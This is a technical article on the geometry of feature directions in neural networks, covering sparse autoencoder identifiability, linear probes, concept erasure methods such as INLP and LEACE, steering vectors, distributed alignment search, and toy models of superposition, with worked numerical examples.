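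The dictionary's coherence μ, its largest absolute cosine similarity, gives a simple answer. Suppose m directions are linearly dependent, so that a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ = 0 with no coefficient equal to zero, and let a₁ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the dot product with d₁ shows that a₁ must cancel against m − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ|a₁|. So (m − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means that the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest dependent set, is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with k active entries is unique when the spark exceeds 2k, and therefore when

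k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The same condition guarantees that some standard algorithms find the code. The limit on k loosens as μ falls and disappears when μ is zero, which is the orthogonal case.

An overcomplete dictionary cannot bring μ down to zero. The squared dot products among n unit vectors in d dimensions, counting each vector with itself, add up to at least n²/d. Removing the n self-products and averaging over the remaining n(n − 1) gives the Welch bound:

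μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0135. If every pair of directions in a dictionary had this absolute cosine, codes with up to 37 active entries would be guaranteed to be unique. Random directions have a coherence between 0.09 and 0.10, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to about five active entries.

SAEs used in practice go well past these limits. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 80 of them active at a time, on Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the guarantee can cover at most 36 active latents for any dictionary of that size.

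These guarantees, however, cover the worst case, in which every interfering direction overlaps by the maximum amount and with the same sign. This rarely happens. Any 4,096 random directions in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent with probability one, so if there is no noise, every code with up to 2,048 active entries is unique in a random dictionary. But finding that code is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more useful estimate. According to the summary in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024), recovery succeeds with high probability when d exceeds a constant times k·log(n/k). The number of dimensions needed then grows roughly in proportion to k, whereas under the coherence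 guarantee it grows as k².

All of this assumes the dictionary is known, but an SAE must learn it. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives general conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest codes is unique and changes only a little when the data contain noise. Some or all of its directions can be recoverable even if the researcher overestimates its size. Wang and colleagues also cite a result by Song and colleagues that if a TopK SAE achieves perfect reconstruction with k active latents, the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k and the learned directions are unique up to order and scale. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so this result does not apply to them directly.

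Even when the true dictionary is unique, training may not find it. In a synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, each input combined five of 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. The true dictionary was almost certainly identifiable. Yet the directions learned by a standard TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true ones after the best one-to-one matching. The same measure between separate training runs was 0.57. A variant that forces the latents into a fixed order reached 0.81 against the true directions on the same data, so much of the shortfall came from the training method rather than from ambiguity in the data.

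### Near-orthogonality returns through the encoder

Suppose an SAE has learned the 60-degree pair perfectly, so that d₁ = w₁ and d₂ = w₂, and its encoder computes latent 1 from the input's dot product with w₁. When only feature 2 is active, at value 1, that dot product is 0.5. Keeping latent 1 off requires a threshold of 0.5, which a ReLU encoder implements as a bias of −0.5. The bias also applies when only feature 1 is active, so a true value of 2 comes out as 1.5. If feature 2 can reach 2, the threshold has to rise to 1, and the same value of feature 1 comes out as 1.

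JumpReLU separates deciding whether a latent is on from estimating its value. With a threshold of 0.5 and no bias, it outputs 2 when feature 1 is active alone at value 2. When feature 2 is also active, at value 1, the dot product is 2.5, so JumpReLU outputs 2.5 instead of 2. It also misses feature 1 whenever the dot product for that feature stays below the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed JumpReLU to address this trade-off between false alarms and shrunken values. They compared SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, an earlier design with a similar threshold, and at least as well as TopK. The comparison shows a separate threshold is useful, but it doesn't measure how much of the original error came from overlapping directions.

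A separate reading vector solves the two-feature problem. The vector r₁ = (1, −0.577) from the first section has dot product 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, so the encoder needs no threshold. SAEs can learn such vectors because the encoder's rows do not have to equal the decoder's directions. This solution fails when the dictionary becomes overcomplete, for example when we add a third feature with direction w₃ = (0.5, −0.866), which is 60 degrees from w₁ on the other side. When only feature 3 is active, at value 1, r₁ gives a false reading of 1 for feature 1, while w₁ would give 0.5. No other vector that reads feature 1 correctly can keep both false readings below 0.5. Since w₂ + w₃ = w₁, its false readings from features 2 and 3 must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

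The formula for the best code makes the missing step visible. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, rederives a classical result for the L1 loss. With centred activations and directions of length one, every active latent in the best code satisfies

zᵢ = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ − λ/2

where the sum runs over the other latents. The sum is exactly the interference. For x = 2w₁ + w₂ and a negligible penalty, the formula gives 2.5 − 0.5·1 = 2 for latent 1 and 2 − 0.5·2 = 1 for latent 2. A standard encoder has no such sum, because it computes all the latents at once and would need to know the other values first. When the directions are orthogonal the sum is zero, and a standard encoder can be exactly optimal. It can also be optimal when no two directions have a positive dot product, but at most 2d directions can meet that condition.

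O'Neill and colleagues proved a more general version of this limit. They call the difference between the encoder's code and the best available code the amortization gap. An encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinear function must have a nonzero gap if the inputs can include every combination of up to k active features, with k at least 2. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees a unique answer. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem from O'Neill and colleagues concerns all sparse inputs, so it doesn't rule out success on easier data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are extremely sparse, but in general it may shrink or lose some of them.

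*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark with known features, shows roughly how large the problem is. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each input at values mostly around 4 to 5. The feature directions are close to random, and on average each feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. The activation vectors have an average length of 28, so a dot product with an unrelated direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1. Because more than 16,000 inactive features could each produce a false alarm, limiting false alarms to about one per input would take a threshold near 4. That threshold would miss roughly a third of the real activations, even for an encoder that used every true direction. None of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on this benchmark recovered the features perfectly.

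One response is to replace the single step with several. Matching pursuit picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. For x = 2w₁ + w₂, it assigns 2.5 to latent 1 and then 0.75 to latent 2, whereas a single round of dot products gives 2.5 and 2. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the chosen values after each step, gets exactly 2 and 1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which builds matching pursuit into an SAE, describes the result as conditional orthogonality. The remainder after each step is at right angles to the direction just chosen, but the dictionary as a whole can contain strongly overlapping directions.

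*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared the matching-pursuit SAE with four standard SAEs on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 latents with ten active. The matching-pursuit SAE learned a more coherent dictionary than the others, but the directions it combined for any one image overlapped less. Among the standard SAEs, TopK learned the least coherent dictionary and ReLU the most coherent. Every SAE saw the same images, so the encoder affects the angles that a researcher measures. The test can't show which angles are right, because nobody knows the true parts of a handwritten digit.

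A stronger encoder can also improve reconstruction without learning the true features. On SynthSAEBench, where those features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs did this by exploiting the noise from overlapping features. O'Neill and colleagues reported a more favourable result for a different design. On GPT-2, their encoder with extra layers gave more interpretable latents than a standard SAE.

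Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder partly because they worried that iterative methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Like the encoder, an MLP layer computes one dot product per neuron and then applies a simple nonlinear function. If a feature is too entangled for the encoder to detect, the next layer may not be able to use it directly either. This is a reasonable defence of the encoder as a model of what a single layer can detect, but it is weaker for features that the network untangles over several layers, and it does not make the encoder's output values correct.

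### The shapes that each type of SAE can detect

Looking at which inputs switch a latent on makes the encoder's assumption clearer. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025) call these inputs the latent's receptive field and work out its shape for each type of SAE. A latent can match a concept perfectly only if its receptive field can cover the concept's inputs and no others.

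| SAE type | Shape of a latent's receptive field | What concepts must be like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | A union of wedges that widen outward | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of latents |

The boundary is flat because the latent applies a threshold to a single dot product. Orthogonal features always satisfy the requirement in the first row, and so does the 60-degree pair if latent 1 uses r₁. With the third feature added, no flat boundary can separate all inputs that contain feature 1 from those that don't, because w₁ and w₂ + w₃ are the same point.

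Hindupur and colleagues first tested the flat-boundary requirement on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could easily cut off clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified a far cluster perfectly, scoring 1 on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses. For a near cluster, their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both.

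A second experiment tested whether TopK can handle concepts of different dimensions. It used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and could stay within the same error limit on nearly all of them.

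Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE to meet both requirements. It measures the distance from the input to a set of learned reference points instead of taking dot products, then makes the latents share a fixed total activation. SpaDE scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster. It had the most selective latents in two tests on trained networks. One used small transformers trained on an artificial English grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. The other used DINOv2, an image model, on ten classes of photographs, and SpaDE identified four classes perfectly.

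These experiments are good evidence that the choice of SAE affects which concepts appear. Plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are therefore not enough to compare SAEs, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025). The experiments are weaker evidence about overlapping feature directions, because the concepts were mutually exclusive clusters, such as nouns and verbs, while the linear representation hypothesis is about features that add together on one input. Under that hypothesis, two clusters at different distances along the same line would be one feature at two strengths, so an SAE would be right to merge them. The DINOv2 test also used only 200 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, so its dictionaries were not overcomplete. The case for other shapes is stronger where a feature is curved, as days of the week can be.

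### Which features an optimal dictionary keeps apart

Dorrell analyzes what the sparsity objective would do with a perfect encoder. For the L1 loss with nonnegative latent values, the analysis gives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy.

For each input on which a given latent i is inactive, we can list the value of every other latent j divided by j's average over all inputs. The list of numbers 1 − cos θᵢⱼ, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between directions i and j, must equal some weighted average of these lists (that is, it must lie in their convex hull). If the condition fails, a small change to the code lowers the loss, so training should move away from that solution.

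With only two latents, the condition is that while the first is off, the second must sometimes be at or below 1 − cos θ times its average and sometimes at or above that value. The factor 1 − cos θ is 0.5 for directions 60 degrees apart and 1 for orthogonal directions. The table applies this condition to features that are either off or on at a fixed strength.

| How the two features occur | Second feature while the first is off, relative to its average | 60 degrees (needs 0.5) | 90 degrees (needs 1) |
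|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each on for 10% of inputs | 0 or 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Never on together, each on for 10% | 0 or 10 | Passes | Passes |
| At least one always on, the second on for 60% | Always 1.67 | Fails | Fails |
| The second on only when the first is | Always 0 | Fails | Fails |

The first two rows pass at every angle, because 1 − cos θ always lies between 0 and 2. The L1 objective can therefore keep rare features separate even when they aren't orthogonal. The last row fails at every angle except zero. Dorrell's example is a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature. An input without a dog never has a labrador, so no optimal dictionary contains both as separate latents, even if the network stores them at right angles. An SAE will instead tend to split "dog" into narrower latents or learn a "dog" latent that doesn't fire in places where "labrador" is active.

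An optimal dictionary can also contain latents for combinations of features. The input 2w₁ + w₂ has an L1 penalty of 3 when two latents describe it, but only 2.65, the vector's length, when a single latent points in its direction. If the two features were orthogonal, the single latent's penalty would be 2.24, so the L1 penalty favors merging more strongly when features are at right angles. A small dictionary has too few latents to include such combinations. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give a separate latent to every line of data points running out from the offset b. Choosing the number of latents therefore involves an assumption about how finely to divide the data.

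Dorrell tested the condition on a ReLU SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Among the 3,700 latents active often enough to check, none of the 14 million pairs violated it, and neither did sampled groups of up to 100 latents. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, violations became more common the further the layer was from the one it was trained on. Violations also appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. Many of the violations involved a latent that was active only when another was, which is the pattern in the last row of the table.

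The condition is necessary for an optimum but doesn't guarantee one, and its derivation does not account for the limits of a real encoder. This SAE still met the condition, which suggests that its encoder's limits did not keep it far from the kind of solution the objective favours. Meeting the condition is evidence about how well the SAE fits its training data, but a dictionary could meet it with latents that match none of GPT-2's own features.

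## Right angles in probing, concept erasure and steering

PCA and SAEs split activations into many parts without labels. Researchers who have one property in mind, such as whether a statement is true, can label examples and look for that feature alone. Reading the feature takes a reading vector, changing it by addition takes a feature direction, and erasing it takes both. Several popular methods use one vector as both, which works without side effects only if the features are orthogonal.

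### What a probe's weights point to

A linear probe computes θ·x + c and predicts that the feature is present when the result is positive. Training, usually by logistic regression, rewards only accurate predictions, so the weight vector θ is a reading vector. If the activations contain only the 60-degree pair, a probe for feature 1 points along r₁, 30 degrees from w₁.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this tilt for a "truth" feature that overlaps with another feature. Their alternative is the difference of class means,

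θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations with and without the feature. If feature 2 is equally common in both classes, it cancels out and the difference points along w₁. They also prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance Σ within each class, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

If we add independent noise to every direction, with the same variance as feature 2, the probe's best weight vector is only 14 degrees from w₁, because cancelling feature 2 completely would amplify the noise too much.

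Neuroscientists met the same problem when they used classifier weights to infer where in the brain a signal originates. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, so it gives both channels equally large weights, although channel 2 contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who relied on the weights to locate the signal's source could operate in the wrong place.

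The difference of means shifts away from w₁ when the features' values are correlated. Suppose feature 2 is present in three quarters of the texts with feature 1 and in one quarter of the others. The difference is then w₁ + 0.5·w₂, which is 19 degrees from w₁, while a noise-free probe still gives r₁. Paired texts can help because subtracting within a pair cancels whatever both texts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

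Marks and Tegmark compared how well difference-of-means and logistic regression vectors change a model's behaviour. They trained both kinds of probe on five sets of statements, then added or subtracted each vector while Llama 2 models classified statements about Spanish words as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones, or the reverse. With probes trained on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 for turning false into true in the 13-billion-parameter model, while logistic regression scored 0.13. The difference of means scored higher in all ten comparisons on this model and in seven of ten on the 70-billion-parameter model, although the two kinds of probe were similarly accurate as classifiers.

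Part of this gap may come from the lengths of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on its own probe as the average true statement. In the running example, the scaled probe vector is 0.75·r₁ = w₁ − 0.5·w₂. Adding it supplies the right amount of feature 1 but also removes half a unit of feature 2. It is also 13 percent shorter than w₁, and this shortfall grows with the angle between the probe's vector and w₁.

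None of this requires features to be orthogonal, since a single probe can point anywhere. Forcing several probes to be perpendicular introduces the assumption. If we fix the first probe at r₁, a second probe perpendicular to it must point along w₂ instead of r₂. On the input x = 2w₁ + w₂, this second probe reads feature 2 as 2 instead of 1.

### Orthogonal and oblique projection

Projecting out a direction makes the same assumption with only one vector. An orthogonal projection measures how much of a unit vector v the activations contain and subtracts that amount:

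x → x − (v·x)v.

An oblique projection measures with one vector and subtracts another:

x → x − (r·x)w, where r·w = 1.

There are three natural ways to remove feature 1 from the 60-degree pair:

| Projection | w₁ becomes | w₂ becomes | 2w₁ + w₂ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, along w₁ | 0 | w₂ − 0.5·w₁ | w₂ − 0.5·w₁ |
| Orthogonal, along r₁ | 0.5·w₂ | w₂ | 2w₂ |
| Oblique, measuring with r₁ and subtracting w₁ | 0 | w₂ | w₂ |

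Projecting out w₁ removes too much, because the dot product w₁·x includes interference from feature 2. A later layer that reads feature 1 through r₁ now gets −0.5 instead of 0. A newly trained probe would not reveal this error. It would correctly show that feature 1 is gone, because the remaining activations all lie on one line and depend only on feature 2.

Projecting along r₁ sets the original probe's output to zero, but half of feature 1 remains and is indistinguishable from feature 2. Only the oblique projection leaves exactly w₂.

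*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) derives the distortion that the oblique projection causes. Let ρ be the cosine between two feature directions. Projecting out one orthogonally leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, or 75 percent at 60 degrees. Any linear map that removes one direction and keeps the other intact must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor, which is also the length of each feature's reading vector, rises steeply as the angle shrinks.

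If two features point in opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues trained 30 small networks that stored 16 features in four dimensions, with two of the features, A and B, pointing in opposite directions. Removing B's direction raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, an oblique method described below, raised it almost as much, to 0.044. Suppressing B only at the network's output left the error on A unchanged.

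### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, repeats the projection along a probe's weights. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects its weight vector out of the activations, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until none beats guessing the most common class. The activations no longer vary along the earlier weight vectors, so each new one is perpendicular to all of them. For a yes-or-no concept, n rounds with unit weight vectors v₁ to vₙ give

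P = I − v₁v₁ᵀ − v₂v₂ᵀ − … − vₙvₙᵀ.

For the 60-degree pair, INLP's first round removes r₁ and leaves every activation on the line through w₂, at position z₂ + 0.5·z₁. That position still predicts feature 1, so the second round removes w₂ as well. This leaves nothing of either feature, although INLP was applied only to remove feature 1.

Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent. On biographies represented by the language model BERT, 300 rounds reduced the gender gap in profession predictions by about half and lowered their accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

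They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions, but a later theorem undermines that reading. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean. For a yes-or-no concept, removing the one direction along which the two means differ is therefore enough. The BERT experiment had a harder target because each round trained on a single profession, but with only 28 professions, there were at most 28 such differences to remove from the training data. The large number of rounds reflects INLP's choice of directions more than how the model stores gender.

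*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with one orthogonal projection along the difference of means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers equally well. The paper attributed INLP's additional effects to the loss of dimensions, not to removing gender more thoroughly.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) proves that INLP's perpendicular steps are optimal when the loss is a Rayleigh quotient, the kind of expression that PCA maximizes, and gives a counterexample for linear regression. The 60-degree pair is another counterexample, because projecting along w₁ would have made feature 1 unpredictable in one step.

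### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest edit that makes a concept linearly unpredictable. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, μ their mean, and K the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept labels. A linear map P erases the concept if and only if PK = 0. Among all such maps, LEACE uses

x → x − A⁺ΠA(x − μ).

The matrix A whitens the activations, giving them equal variance in all directions and no correlations. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of AK, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE therefore still projects at right angles, but in coordinates fitted to the data. In the original coordinates, the projection is usually oblique.

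For a single yes-or-no concept, K has one column u, which points along the difference of class means, and the formula becomes

x → x − (q·(x − μ))u, where q = Σ⁻¹u / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The vector q is proportional to the weights of a linear-regression probe, so LEACE measures with the probe and subtracts along the difference of means. For the 60-degree pair, when the values are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, q is r₁ and u is w₁, so LEACE turns x = 2w₁ + w₂ into exactly w₂.

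An orthogonal projection always finds the nearest point in a given subspace, but the condition PK = 0 specifies only what must be removed and leaves the choice of subspace open. An oblique projection onto a different subspace can therefore make a smaller average edit. In the example, the average squared change is 1.25 for the orthogonal projection along w₁ and 1 for LEACE.

The choice of projection can change conclusions about what a model uses. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that also equalizes the class means but projects orthogonally. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone gives a lower loss than SAL did, 2.90. Removing random subspaces of the same size had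 almost no effect. SAL also lacks LEACE's constant offset, so the projection may not explain the whole difference. SAL gave the larger loss on all seven models they tested, so an experiment that used only SAL would have overstated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

INLP and LEACE also gave different results on BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech predictable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but erasing with LEACE did the most at layer 11. A researcher asking where BERT relies on parts of speech would therefore reach different conclusions depending on the method.

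LEACE's oblique projections can lengthen activations, and when Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, some models' activations grew until the computation failed. SAL never caused this, because its projection is orthogonal and cannot lengthen a vector. To prevent the growth, they blended the oblique and orthogonal projections whenever LEACE would increase the total variance, and the blend still erases the concept.

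Correlation between feature values causes damage whatever the angle between the features' directions. If the values of features 1 and 2 have variance one and correlation 0.5, u is w₁ + 0.5·w₂, and LEACE leaves (z₂ − 0.5·z₁)w₂. It has to change feature 2 because an intact feature 2 would still predict feature 1. In an extreme case from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept to erase was a vector with as many independent components as the activations, and it covaried at least slightly with every direction. Only the zero map met LEACE's condition, so the erasure removed everything.

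Measuring activations with one vector and pushing them along another can also improve steering. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues, in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), analysed an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. They showed that the edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Training a separate "sensing vector" to set the strength, while keeping the push direction the same, could improve the results further.

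### Swapping subspaces with distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention tests a claim about how a model computes by swapping a feature's value between inputs. Researchers run the model on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy part of the source's activations into the base run, and then complete the base run. If that part holds one variable of a proposed algorithm, the model's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match.

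*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Copying neuron 1's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should change the answer to true, but the output is −0.26, which counts as false. If the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before values are swapped, every swap succeeds.

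Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. It assigns different variables to different groups of rotated coordinates, which form orthogonal subspaces. For one variable, software often learns only k perpendicular unit vectors, as *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, describes. With these vectors as the columns of Q, the swap is

x_new = x_base + QQᵀ(x_source − x_base).

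The researcher chooses k, although a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size of each subspace too.

Because of the orthogonality constraint, a swap within a subspace leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If each variable has its own orthogonal subspace, as the hidden processes did in the small transformers of Shai and colleagues, researchers can swap one variable without disturbing the others.

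DAS cannot cleanly swap one variable when the variables' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose both features of the 60-degree pair are 0 in the base and the source is 2w₁ + w₂. Swapping only feature 1 should give 2w₁. A swap along w₁ gives 2.5w₁, which has too much of feature 1. A swap along r₁ gives 2w₁ − w₂, which has the right amount of feature 1 but changes feature 2 from 0 to −1. Swapping more dimensions would not help, because a clean swap needs a subspace that contains w₁ and is perpendicular to w₂, which is impossible when w₁ itself is not perpendicular to w₂.

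This limit comes from the search, not from swapping itself. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any invertible map, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in these more general terms. A map that takes the dot products of x with r₁ and r₂ would put the two feature values in separate coordinates, making every swap exact.

High interchange accuracy is not evidence that variables are orthogonal. If the model chooses between two answers, a feature value of 2.5 may give the same answer as 2. Even with a perfect score, a subspace may not represent what it seems to. Geiger and colleagues reached 100 percent on a task about whether one sentence implies another, using a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". Closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the two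 words, from which a later part of the model could compute the relation.

Fitting DAS separately to each variable also means that nothing prevents their subspaces from overlapping. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) did this for a Llama model solving problems about cyclic concepts. Just before the layer where the model combines the starting concept with the offset to add to it, the subspaces for these two variables overlapped much more than random subspaces do. The variables may share directions, or the subspace DAS found for one may have captured part of the other.

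### Orthogonal directions that still interact

Even exactly orthogonal directions can affect each other, because later layers are nonlinear. For example, if two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a later neuron might read along (0.707, 0.707) and output only the amount above 1. Adding either feature alone at value 1 gives a reading of 0.707 and no output. Adding both gives a reading of 1.414 and an output of 0.414. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) identifies the main danger in combining steering vectors as this kind of overlap with other dictionary directions, rather than overlap between the vectors themselves.

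Normalization also makes perpendicular directions interact, because transformers typically rescale activations before each block uses them. If an activation vector (1, 0) gains 2 units in the perpendicular direction and is then scaled back to length one, its first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.45.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train steering vectors in common language models for chosen tasks, such as making responses negative in tone. In one experiment, adding a single direction at four different strengths steered for four different tasks, one at each strength. This contradicts the idea that a longer vector means more of the same feature. In another experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their features.

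One objection to optimized vectors is that they are unnatural, because gradient descent can search for unusual inputs to the later layers, while a difference of means at least summarizes activations that the model produced from text. Hewitt rejects this distinction because averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

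The linear representation hypothesis describes the activations that a model produces, while Hewitt's experiments test how later layers respond to vectors added from outside, so the hypothesis and Hewitt's results could both be true. For example, if an added vector overlaps with many reading vectors whose thresholds differ, increasing its strength could activate one behaviour after another, with later ones suppressing earlier ones, even if the model stored every feature as a direction. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

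For steering, though, how natural a vector is matters less than its effect on the model. Researchers still have to test two steering vectors together, at the strengths they plan to use, even when they know the vectors are orthogonal.

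## What theory and small models predict about angles

The size of the errors made by the methods in the earlier sections depends on the actual angles between a network's features. Small models are useful for studying what determines those angles, because researchers choose the features and can read their directions from the trained weights. In these models, features overlap when dimensions are scarce, and the overlap can hurt or help depending on which features occur together. Networks with more dimensions than they need tend to represent separate variables at right angles.

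### Opposite pairs and polygons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to compress n feature values into d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and then restore them. If z is the list of feature values and the columns of W are the feature directions, the network computes

ẑ = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

where b holds one bias per feature and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ẑ and z. Because W appears twice, each feature's direction also serves as its reading vector. For feature i, the input to the ReLU is

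‖wᵢ‖²zᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is interference. In the basic experiments, the feature values were independent of one another, never negative, and usually zero.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and their directions are +1 and −1. With no bias, the ReLU recovers both values exactly unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of p. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, sharing the dimension cuts the error by a factor of 50. The ReLU is essential because a linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's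 variance, however rare the features are.

Opposite directions work well because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have the same advantage. A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, but if all three are active at the same value, their vectors sum to zero and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one. Our 60-degree pair produces positive interference, which passes through the ReLU. Removing it requires a negative bias, which also shrinks the true values, as in a ReLU SAE. Angles of 90 degrees or more are therefore better for sparse, independent features.

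The trained networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (two parallel squares, one rotated relative to the other). A single network often contained several of these shapes, each in a subspace orthogonal to the others. Some features had their own dimension and others were not represented at all, depending on how sparse they were and how heavily the loss weighted them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues regarded the detailed list of shapes as tentative.

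Later work shows how much the shapes depend on the set-up. In 2022, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a related model with a quadratic loss, which in some cases favoured one large group of overlapping features over several small shapes. In that model, features can share dimensions when their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred value divided by the square of its variance. A feature that is either on or off has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on for less than about 21 percent of inputs. For the original model with two features in one dimension and no biases, Tom McGrath calculated that both directions can point the same way when the features are important and often active, even though their values are independent.

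### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues measured how much of the space each feature takes up with

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum now includes feature i itself. The result is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. These fractions can add up to at most d. Each feature of the 60-degree pair takes up 0.8 of a dimension, so together they account for only 1.6 of the plane's two dimensions. Adding the third feature from the SAE section, w₃ = (0.5, −0.866), brings each fraction to 2/3 and the total to exactly 2.

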